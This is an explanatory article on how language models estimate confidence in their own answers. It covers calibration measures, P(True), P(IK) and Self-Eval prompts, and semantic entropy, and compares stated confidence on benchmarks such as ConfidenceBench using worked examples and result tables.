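# Self-knowledge tuning and self-evaluation: how language models estimate confidence in their own answers

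## What confidence and calibration mean for a language model

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its wrong answers to factual questions often read as smoothly as its right ones, so anyone who relies on its answers needs to know how likely each one is to be correct. A model's confidence is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates this likelihood, however a researcher obtains it.

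Self-evaluation is one way to obtain a model's confidence. A researcher shows the model its own answer and asks whether the answer is true. Self-Knowledge Tuning, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a model to make this judgment more accurately. The judgments then serve as labels for a further round of training that aims to make the model's answers more factual. Two properties make confidence useful here, and it can have either without the other. Confidence can match the model's success rate, so that answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and it can rank right answers above wrong ones.

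### How a model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

$$P(u_1,\dots,u_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(u_i\mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})$$

The program may take the most probable token each time, which researchers call greedy decoding, or draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. Random draws can produce different answers to the same question on different runs.

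Developers set these probabilities by training the model in stages, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues describe in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Pre-training adjusts the model's parameters so that it gives high probability to the actual next token across trillions of tokens of text. This produces a "base model". Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on prompts paired with good responses. Preference training makes the model favor responses that people or another model judged better, either through a separate reward model or directly, as in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check often supplies the score.

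### Why a probable sentence can be false

Pre-training rewards a language model for giving high probability to text that people wrote. The objective has no term for truth, so a false sentence of the right form can be as probable as a true one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) call plausible falsehoods of this kind "hallucinations". They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

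Training text contains a strong pattern for what a birthday looks like and none for which day belongs to which person. For each person, 364 wrong dates fit the sentence as well as the right one does. Kalai and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem. Take any base model and use it as a classifier, which accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible errors. Test the classifier on an even mixture of valid statements and random errors. The rate at which the model generates errors then obeys

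$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the classifier's error rate and $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, is the gap between the total probability that the model and the training text give to the accepted statements, and ordinary pre-training tends to make it small. Where no pattern separates true statements from false ones, the classifier must often fail, so the model must often generate errors. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of all birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no mistakes.

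The theorem does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a system that answers a fixed list of questions and outputs "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. They argue that the way developers grade models has kept later training from producing more abstention. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give credit only for correct answers, so a model can score higher by guessing than by admitting it doesn't know.

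### Missing facts and facts that a model fails to recall

When a model answers wrongly, it has often learned the relevant fact, though the birthday example suggests otherwise. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, give the example of a model that can state that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fails when a user asks which famous band played its first gig there.

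To separate the two cases, they tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model reproduced it in more than half of its attempts when given the preceding Wikipedia text. They counted it as known only if the model correctly answered each of four questions more than half the time: two wordings in the original direction and two in reverse. "Known" here refers only to reliable answers, not to awareness. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when answering without intermediate reasoning. With reasoning turned on, models built for it recalled 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but not recalled directly.

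Most importantly for self-evaluation, nearly all the models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer. When they chose from four options, the reverse questions were no harder, and nine of the 13 models did better on them than on direct questions. So a model can pick out a correct answer that it fails to produce. This ability could make self-evaluation useful if it carries over to judging answers the model proposes itself.

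Sampling many answers to the same question also turns up correct answers that greedy decoding misses. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) took questions that three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had answered wrongly and drew 128 random answers to each. They also trained the models by reinforcement learning on questions about other facts. The trained models answered about 52% of the questions correctly when the right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of the 128 samples, and 6–13% when it had never appeared. Because the training questions excluded the tested facts, Yang and colleagues conclude that training mostly made existing low-probability answers more likely. However, a correct answer that appears only rarely is weak evidence of knowledge on its own, since a program guessing birthdays at random would hit the right date about half the time within 256 tries.

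*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) tested the distinction by changing models' internal activations in a way that should help only if the model already holds the correct fact. This removed up to 22% of the errors on facts that the models held, and less than 8% of the errors on facts that they lacked. Both kinds of error occurred with high certainty as well as low. This is a problem for any estimate of confidence, because a wrong answer that a model gives with near certainty can look just like a right one.

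### From token probabilities to confidence

A language model's token probabilities do not directly give its confidence in an answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, use the example of a model asked for the capital of France, which might answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Each sentence has its own probability, which can be low just because the same answer can be worded in many ways. To measure confidence by sampling agreement instead, they draw many answers, group them by meaning and take the share that falls in the largest group. If 60 of 100 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 0.6. Researchers can also ask the model to write out a figure (stated confidence), or use P(True), the probability that the model puts on "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is true.

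These figures need not agree. Sampling agreement measures how often a model generates an answer. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) stress in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that treating this frequency as the probability of being right requires a further assumption. Whatever their source, the figures have to be tested against whether the answers are correct.

Calibration is the match between confidence and success rate. Kalai and colleagues use the standard comparison with a weather forecaster: when a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. The match holds only for a particular set of questions. Matta and colleagues point out that confidence scores calibrated over a whole benchmark can be far off on one topic or difficulty level within it.

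Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It depends only on the order of the confidence figures, so halving them all would leave it unchanged but ruin calibration. Which property matters more depends on the use. A doctor who wants to act on an answer only if it has a 95% chance of being right needs calibration. An editor with time to check the ten shakiest claims in an article needs only discrimination, and so does a method that marks the better of two answers for training.

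### Three measures

Suppose a model gives $N$ answers, with confidence $c_i$ for answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bands of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its number of answers $n_b$:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}_b-\text{acc}_b\bigr|$$

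The Brier score needs no bands. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

For both, 0 is perfect and lower is better. The third measure, AUROC (short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"), compares every right answer with every wrong one. With $m$ right answers and $k$ wrong ones,

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{mk}\sum_{i\,\text{right}}\;\sum_{j\,\text{wrong}}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i>c_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[c_i=c_j]\Bigr)$$

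where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains the result as a bet. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins: 0.5 is a coin flip and 1 is perfect.

ECE has two weaknesses for comparing models. It changes with the choice of bands, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Confidence Bench*, and it changes with accuracy. A model that attaches confidence 0.9 to every answer has an ECE of 0.4 if half of its answers are right and 0.1 if 80% are right, although its confidence figures are equally uninformative in both cases. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows that the Brier score also changes with accuracy, so training that only makes a model more accurate can appear to have improved its confidence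 estimates.

The Brier score has one advantage over ECE: it is a proper scoring rule, meaning its expected value is best when the stated confidence equals the true probability of being right. But it combines calibration and discrimination in a single number, so a reader can't tell which of them is responsible for a poor score.

### A worked example: 100 open conjectures

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) give an example small enough to work through by hand. In August 2026 they asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses differential equations to study curved spaces. They told it to choose problems it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability of success for each, then worked on all of them until September 1 with access to the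 web, computation tools and parallel copies of itself. Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, verified the solutions.

Khaitan and colleagues removed 13 problems from the main analysis. Eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts. Three had no clear true-or-false statement. The wording of the other two left out conditions, and the model's answers relied on those omissions, so they did not settle the intended conjectures. On the remaining 87 problems, the mean forecast was 0.617. The model solved nine, a success rate of 0.103.

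| Forecast band | Problems | Solved | Mean forecast | Success rate | Gap | Gap × share of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 2 | 0.525 | 0.048 | 0.477 | 0.2303 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 1 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 0.568 | 0.1240 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 3 | 0.724 | 0.176 | 0.548 | 0.1071 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 3 | 0.825 | 0.375 | 0.450 | 0.0414 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.900 | 0.0103 |

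The last column sums to an ECE of 0.513. Because the forecasts were too high in every band, the ECE equals the mean forecast minus the success rate, apart from rounding.

The Brier score was 0.351. A forecast of 0.85 adds 0.0225 to the sum of squared errors if the model solves the problem and 0.7225 if it fails, and the model failed most of the problems. A forecast of 0.5 for every problem, which requires no knowledge of the problems, would have scored better, at 0.25.

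The forecasts were better at ranking the problems. Pairing each of the nine successes with each of the 78 failures gives 702 pairs. The success had the higher forecast in about 501 of them, counting ties as half, which gives an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 0.75 (23.5%) and five of the other 70 (7.1%). A mathematician with time for only a few of the problems would have done well to start with those that had the highest forecasts.

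If all 87 forecasts were replaced with the overall success rate, 0.103, every problem would fall into one band where confidence equals accuracy, so ECE would be 0. The Brier score would be 0.103 × 0.897, or about 0.093, roughly a quarter of the model's. The constant forecast would therefore score much better than the model on both measures. But AUROC would be 0.5 because every pair would be tied, so the forecast would give a mathematician no reason to try one problem before another.

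The model's own forecasts are usefully ordered but too high, which can be corrected by lowering them, while no such adjustment can give a constant forecast a useful order. Subtracting 0.513 from each of the model's forecasts, and setting the few negative results to zero, would cut the Brier score to about 0.087 and leave AUROC at 0.714. That exact correction requires knowing the outcomes, but a user can estimate from past results roughly how far to lower a model's forecasts.

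The study's limits weaken the ranking result more than the finding of overconfidence. The model chose the problems itself and kept only those it rated at 0.5 or above, so nothing is known about its lower forecasts. Choosing problems with high estimates also tends to select overestimates, so the model might be less overconfident on problems that someone else chose. Khaitan and colleagues do not report how much effort went into each problem. If the model worked longer on those it had rated highly, effort would explain part of the ranking.

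Some of the problems were also closely related. One argument settled two of the nine solved problems and another settled three, so the nine successes were not all independent. To account for this, Khaitan and colleagues took the 92 problems that were still open at the time of the forecasts and resampled them in groups of related problems. The resulting 95% interval for AUROC ran from 0.407 to 0.906, which includes 0.5, the value expected from random guessing.

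## Asking a model whether its own answer is true

In the conjecture example, the model wrote its forecasts as numbers. Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence from the probabilities behind its output, or from how much its answers vary when asked the same question many times. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced two of the probability methods, P(True) and P(IK). Later studies use P(True) as a standard baseline.

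### The True/False question

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic studied base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when they saw lettered options and only had to produce a letter. A letter is a single token, so this format avoids the problem that the same answer can be worded in different ways. But a model can do well by comparing the options, without knowing whether any of them is right. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration got much worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

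The researchers had more success when they showed the model one answer at a time. They gave it a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False, and ended the prompt where the letter should come. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to (A), so the model doesn't have to write anything.

The researchers then applied this prompt to the models' own answers. The tasks were trivia, arithmetic, filling in a missing word in a story, grade-school math problems and short Python programs. Answers from the 52-billion-parameter model with P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. This advantage increased with model size, which suggests that as models get larger, they improve faster at checking answers than at producing them.

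Calibration depended heavily on the prompt. Without examples from the task, P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones but was poorly calibrated. For instance, almost all arithmetic answers scored above 0.5. Adding 20 worked examples from the task to the prompt improved calibration more than AUROC. The examples seem to have corrected the overall level of the probabilities more than they helped the model tell right answers from wrong ones.

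Models are worse at judging their own answers than other answers. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers tend to lie close to its boundary between true and false, or that the model is overconfident about them.

One remedy was to show the model several of its own attempts first. If the question was who the third US president was, the prompt might list five "brainstormed ideas": James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington. The model is then asked whether James Monroe is correct. This improved P(True) significantly on all the short-answer tasks, but helped less with math solutions and programs.

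### Predicting success before answering

Unlike P(True), which is the model's estimate that a proposed answer is correct, P(IK), short for "I know", is its estimate that it will answer correctly, made before it proposes an answer. Kadavath and colleagues added a small output layer to the model and trained the whole model to predict its own success. They sampled 30 of the model's answers to each training question and marked each one right or wrong. If 20 were right, the question appeared in the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know".

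For a question with a share $s$ of right answers, the average training loss for a prediction $p$ is

$$-s\log p-(1-s)\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p=s$. So the training pushes P(IK) toward the model's actual success rate on each question. The success rate isn't always a sign of knowledge, however. If someone asks for a composite number between 1 and 100, a model that names numbers at random will be right about three-quarters of the time.

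The researchers trained one version of the model on trivia questions alone and another on trivia, arithmetic, filling in missing words and Python programs. They did not train either version on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

| Test task | Trained on trivia: AUROC | Brier | Trained on four tasks: AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
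| Missing words | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python programs | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The arithmetic row shows that discrimination can carry over to a new task even when calibration doesn't. The version trained on trivia ranked arithmetic questions very well, yet its Brier score was more than four times that of the version trained on arithmetic. On missing words, the trivia-trained version's Brier score of 0.431 was worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by predicting 0.5 every time, because it gave low probabilities to almost every question. More varied training improved calibration on GSM8K, but it turned a mostly underconfident model into an overconfident one.

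P(IK) changed with information in the prompt, although the training questions came without any supporting text. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the 52-billion-parameter model had a P(IK) of 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised it to 78%.

A high P(IK) might only mean that a question is easy for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with different pre-training data. On the 650 trivia questions that only A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On the 826 that only B answered correctly, B's average was 0.477 and A's was 0.408. Each model therefore predicted its own success better than the other's, but the differences were small, so P(IK) contained only a little information specific to what each model knew.

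*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) later confirmed that this kind of training transfers poorly. It tested a simpler method related to P(IK), in which a small classifier predicts from a model's internal state whether the model will answer correctly. The classifier performed worse when the test questions came from a different dataset than the training questions.

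### The Self-Eval prompt

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, built their method on P(True). Their component for judging answers, Self-Eval, works as follows:

1. An instruction tells the model to evaluate whether the proposed answer is true, using the question and its "internal knowledge". The model gets no documents and no search results.
2. A few worked examples follow, which encourage the model to reply in the expected form.
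3. The prompt gives the question and the proposed answer.
4. It asks whether the answer is "A. True" or "B. False" and ends with the unfinished sentence "The proposed answer is:".
5. A program reads off the probability of "A" as the next token and uses it as the confidence.

A biography can mix true and false claims, so a single verdict on the whole text would mean little. Zhang and colleagues use GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, to split the text into separate claims and turn each one into a question. Self-Eval then scores each claim, and a program averages the scores. The average can hide a low score, since four claims scored 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 average 0.7, the same as four claims scored 0.7 each. The model being tested judges the claims using only its own knowledge, but the method needs a second model to prepare them.

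The prompt gave mixed results on Llama 2 7B, an open model, without further training. AUROC was 0.798 on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, and 0.717 on elementary science questions. It was only 0.595 on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, and close to chance on medical exam questions (0.528) and TruthfulQA (0.513), whose questions invite common misconceptions. The model was judging answer options supplied by the benchmarks. Judging its own answers is much harder for a model, so these figures may overstate how well the prompt works for self-evaluation.

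The model was also substantially overconfident on CommonsenseQA, the dataset for which the researchers plotted calibration. They developed Self-Knowledge Tuning partly to correct such overconfidence.

### Why the raw probability of "Yes" misleads

A model may not reply with either of the two words that a self-evaluation prompt asks for. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, ask "Is this answer correct? Answer only Yes/No" and correct for this by dividing:

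$$\hat c=\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})}$$

Suppose that after one answer a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30 and "No" 0.05, with the other 0.65 going to tokens that might open a longer reply, such as "The". After another answer, it gives "Yes" 0.45 and "No" 0.50. The raw probability of "Yes" ranks the second answer higher, even though "No" is more likely than "Yes" there. The normalized score, which divides the probability of "Yes" by the total for "Yes" and "No", is 0.86 (0.30/0.35) for the first answer and 0.47 (0.45/0.95) for the second, so it ranks them correctly.

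How much normalization helps depends on the model. For Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, it raised AUROC on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA from 0.520 to 0.775. For GLM-4 9B, the average over seven tasks rose only from 0.791 to 0.792. When "Yes" and "No" already take up nearly all the probability, dividing by their sum changes almost nothing. Normalization lowered AUROC in five of the 35 combinations of model and task that Xie and colleagues tested, although they write that it "consistently outperforms" the raw figure. The largest drop was from 0.796 to 0.778.

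They tested five open models with this score. Only three of the seven tasks involved self-evaluation: GSM8K, TriviaQA, and TriviaQA with retrieved documents. In the other four, the model chose from a fixed set of labels, and its confidence was the normalized probability of the label it chose. The last two columns of the table below show averages over only the three self-evaluation tasks.

| Model | Accuracy, seven tasks | AUROC, seven tasks | ECE, seven tasks | AUROC, self-evaluation | ECE, self-evaluation |
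|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 | 0.822 | 0.161 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.4% | 0.810 | 0.116 | 0.827 | 0.110 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.1% | 0.749 | 0.256 | 0.760 | 0.259 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.7% | 0.786 | 0.159 | 0.815 | 0.141 |
| GLM-4 9B | 77.3% | 0.792 | 0.111 | 0.750 | 0.205 |

All five models ranked their answers by likely correctness much better than chance, without any worked examples in the prompt. Their calibration was much weaker. GLM-4 9B had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the five over all seven tasks because of its results on the label tasks. When it judged its own free-form answers, its ECE was 0.205, the second highest.

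The miscalibration typically involved confidence collapsing to nearly 0 or nearly 1. Xie and colleagues sorted Qwen3 4B's TriviaQA answers by confidence into ten equal groups. In the two lowest groups, the average confidence was 0.001 or less, although 17% and 21% of the answers were right. In the top six groups, the average rounded to 1.000, while accuracy ranged from 45% to 94%. In Kadavath and colleagues' base models, by contrast, P(True) without examples typically stayed close to 0.5. Xie and colleagues attribute the collapse to the reinforcement learning that most current models go through.

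AUROC can stay high under these conditions because the answers are still in a useful order. Accuracy rose steadily across the six groups whose confidence rounded to 1.000, so the differences in confidence lay beyond the third decimal place. A program that stores confidence as a whole percentage would lose these differences. The logarithm of P(Yes)/P(No) preserves them, since it is about 7.6 for a confidence of 0.9995 and 13.8 for 0.999999.

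The collapse also makes it hard to choose a threshold. Xie and colleagues built a system that looked up documents only when Qwen3 4B's confidence in its first answer fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup from 25% to only 31%. Even so, looking up documents for the 25% of questions where the model was least confident raised accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, about half of the 17.8-point gain from looking them up for every question.

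### Tasks on which P(True) fails

P(True) can work well on one task and fail on another, even with the same model. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared it with confidence taken directly from the probabilities of multiple-choice options. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, P(True) raised AUROC for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.555 to 0.886. On TruthfulQA, it raised the same model's AUROC only from 0.593 to 0.667, and it lowered AUROC for two other models, from 0.614 to 0.494 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B and from 0.562 to 0.363 for TinyLlama. TinyLlama's result means it usually gave its wrong answers higher scores than its right ones.

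The size of the gain on ARC-Challenge partly reflects a weak baseline. Phalod's main comparison averaged each option's log-probability over its tokens, which for Qwen ranked answers hardly better than chance. Summing the token log-probabilities instead often gave a stronger baseline, and it requires no extra work from the model, which has already computed them. The wording of the question also affected scores. A smaller Qwen model scored 0.548 on TruthfulQA with one prompt and 0.620 with another that presented the task as an audit.

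P(True) failed even more clearly on questions about tables. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), it had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.61 on three models. For Google's Gemini, it scored 0.507, against 0.812 for stated confidence. These results limit what one can conclude from Kadavath and colleagues' five tasks, because a model that evaluates its trivia answers well may do no better than chance when it evaluates its answers about tables.

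### Comparing many answers to the same question

Sampling agreement, the share of repeated answers that mean the same thing, doesn't require a verdict from the model. Suppose ten answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" come out as follows:

| Answer | Times | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 4 | Canberra |
| "It's Canberra" | 2 | Canberra |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 1 | Canberra |
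| "Sydney" | 2 | Sydney |
| "Melbourne" | 1 | Melbourne |

Seven of the ten answers mean Canberra, so the sampling agreement for Canberra is 0.7. Counting exact wordings would have given only 0.4.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced, measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. If a share $p_c$ of the answers has meaning $c$, it is

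$$SE=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$$

The shares 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give a semantic entropy of 0.80. Treating the five wordings as five different answers would give 1.47 and make the model look much less certain than it is. Semantic entropy is 0 if all ten answers agree and 2.30 if all ten differ. It also depends on how the minority answers are distributed, which sampling agreement ignores. If all three minority answers had been "Sydney", agreement would still be 0.7, but semantic entropy would fall to 0.61.

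Kuhn and colleagues group the answers using a separate, smaller language model that checks whether each of two answers implies the other in the context of the question. Its decisions matched human labels on 93% of 300 examples from one dataset and 96% of 300 from another. Kuhn and colleagues' original version weights each answer by its token probabilities, but Farquhar and colleagues found that counting answers, as in the example above, works about as well. Grouping can still fail, as it did when some answers gave the launch of a satellite TV service as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998. The program counted these as different meanings and reported uncertainty where there was little.

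Confidence estimates based on agreement among sampled answers can be well calibrated without special training. Nakkiran and colleagues found this for nearly all the base models they tested, from half a billion to 72 billion parameters, when the models answered without step-by-step reasoning. They attribute this to the pre-training objective. If a model's most common answers have 70% agreement but are right only 60% of the time, making those answers less probable would lower the training loss. Pre-training should make simple improvements like this, provided the model can predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed.

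Step-by-step reasoning breaks that condition, because the model often can't predict its final answer before working through the problem. On GSM8K, base models that reasoned first were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, even though it made up only a modest share of the samples. Preference training can also worsen calibration, usually by making the model overconfident.

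In direct comparisons, sampling has usually ranked answers better than P(True). Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five datasets, drawing ten answers per question. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), even though the P(True) prompt included the sampled answers and up to 20 worked examples. P(True) improved with model size, so the gap may be smaller for larger models. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods on newer models, including Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3. Two measures of similarity between sampled answers did best overall, but the results varied with the task and with whether the model reasoned before answering.

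Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite when they compared sampling with stated confidence in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. On 100 trivia questions, agreement with three extra answers had an AUROC of 0.765 for one model and 0.790 for another, while stated confidence reached 0.956 and 0.937. Three extra answers allow only four levels of agreement, which leaves many ties, and the models made nine and eight errors, so the exact figures are uncertain.

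A more basic limit is that sampling agreement measures consistency, and a model that has learned a falsehood can repeat it consistently. In four of the nine errors and two of the eight, all the extra answers repeated the mistake. Farquhar and colleagues therefore present semantic entropy as a test for what they call confabulations, errors that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. On TruthfulQA, where models often repeat popular misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy.

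Disagreement among a model's answers can also mislead. Ten answers to "Name a celebrated civil rights leader" could name ten different people and all be right. Kadavath and colleagues saw this in programming, where larger models solved harder problems but often wrote several different correct programs. This made the spread of a model's answers a worse predictor of its success as models grew.

### Cost, access and choice of method

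| Method | What it measures | Work per question | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) or normalized "Yes" | How strongly the model favors "true" for a particular answer | One short check after the answer | Token probabilities |
| P(True) with samples shown | The same, after seeing alternatives | About five answers and one check | Token probabilities |
| P(IK) | How likely the model is to answer a question correctly | One pass before answering, plus earlier training on marked answers | The model's parameters |
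| Sampling agreement | How often answers have the same meaning | Often ten or more answers, plus grouping | Text only |
| Semantic entropy | How widely answers spread over meanings | Often ten or more answers, plus grouping | Text only, if a program counts answers |

Most of the computation in sampling goes into generating the answers. Ten answers take roughly ten times the computation of one, whereas a True/False check adds only one token of output. Grouping ten answers takes at most 45 comparisons, which a much smaller model can handle. A small sample also gives only a rough estimate of how often the model would repeat an answer. If a model would produce its main answer 70% of the time in the long run, that answer's share has a standard error of about 0.14 in a sample of ten and about 0.06 in a sample of 50.

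Some commercial services don't reveal token probabilities, so P(True) can't be read directly. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) includes a version that needs only text. It asks the model for the True/False verdict several times and takes the share of "True" replies. Asking repeatedly removes the cost advantage. It also loses fine differences near 1, since a model with a P(True) of 0.9995 and one with 0.999999 would both almost certainly reply "True" every time.

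The important difference for labelling training data is whether a method scores questions or individual answers. P(IK) and semantic entropy give one score per question, so they can't be used to rank two answers to the same question. P(True) scores each answer separately, and sampling agreement can score an answer by how many of the sampled answers agree with it.

Most of the AUROC figures here are only indirect evidence of how well a method can choose between two answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues, Xie and colleagues and Phalod all scored one answer per question, so a method could do well in their tests partly by telling easy questions from hard ones, which doesn't help with that choice.

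## How accurate a model's stated confidence is

Most people who use a language model don't see its token probabilities or a large sample of its answers, but they can ask it to write a confidence score for each answer. This takes only a few extra tokens.

A model that ends an answer with "Confidence: 95%" generates the "95" as it generates every other token, by computing which tokens are probable at that point. This process does not tie the number to the probability the model gave to its answer. For example, a model might name Sydney as Australia's capital in 20 of 100 attempts, a sampling agreement of 0.2, yet write "95%" after each of those 20 answers. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also warn that stated figures may partly reflect the wording of the prompt.

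*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) showed that a model could learn to state calibrated confidence. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that simply asking models for their confidence produced meaningful figures. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that the figures were often too high but tended to improve as models became more capable.

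### ConfidenceBench

ConfidenceBench, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues released in July 2026, tests stated confidence on 200 multiple-choice questions. The first author wrote the questions by hand and keeps them private so that they don't end up in training data. They come in four kinds, with 50 of each: physical scenes to imagine, calculations with several steps, exact words from well-known books, and "unknowable" facts, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Models are told to pick one of four options and give their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, with 25 meaning a random guess.

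The researchers ran 15 models three times each and tested one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question. Their main measure is the Brier score. Their baseline is someone who guesses at random and states 25% confidence each time, which gives a score of 0.1875, and five models did worse than that.

The random guesser's score is harder to beat than it sounds. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0.24. As with the conjecture forecasts, a fairer comparison is a constant forecast equal to the model's own accuracy $a$, which scores $a(1-a)$, shown in the last column of the table.

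| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | Brier of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 75.8% | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.091 | 0.131 | 0.201 |
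| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.083 | 0.133 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.141 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
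| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

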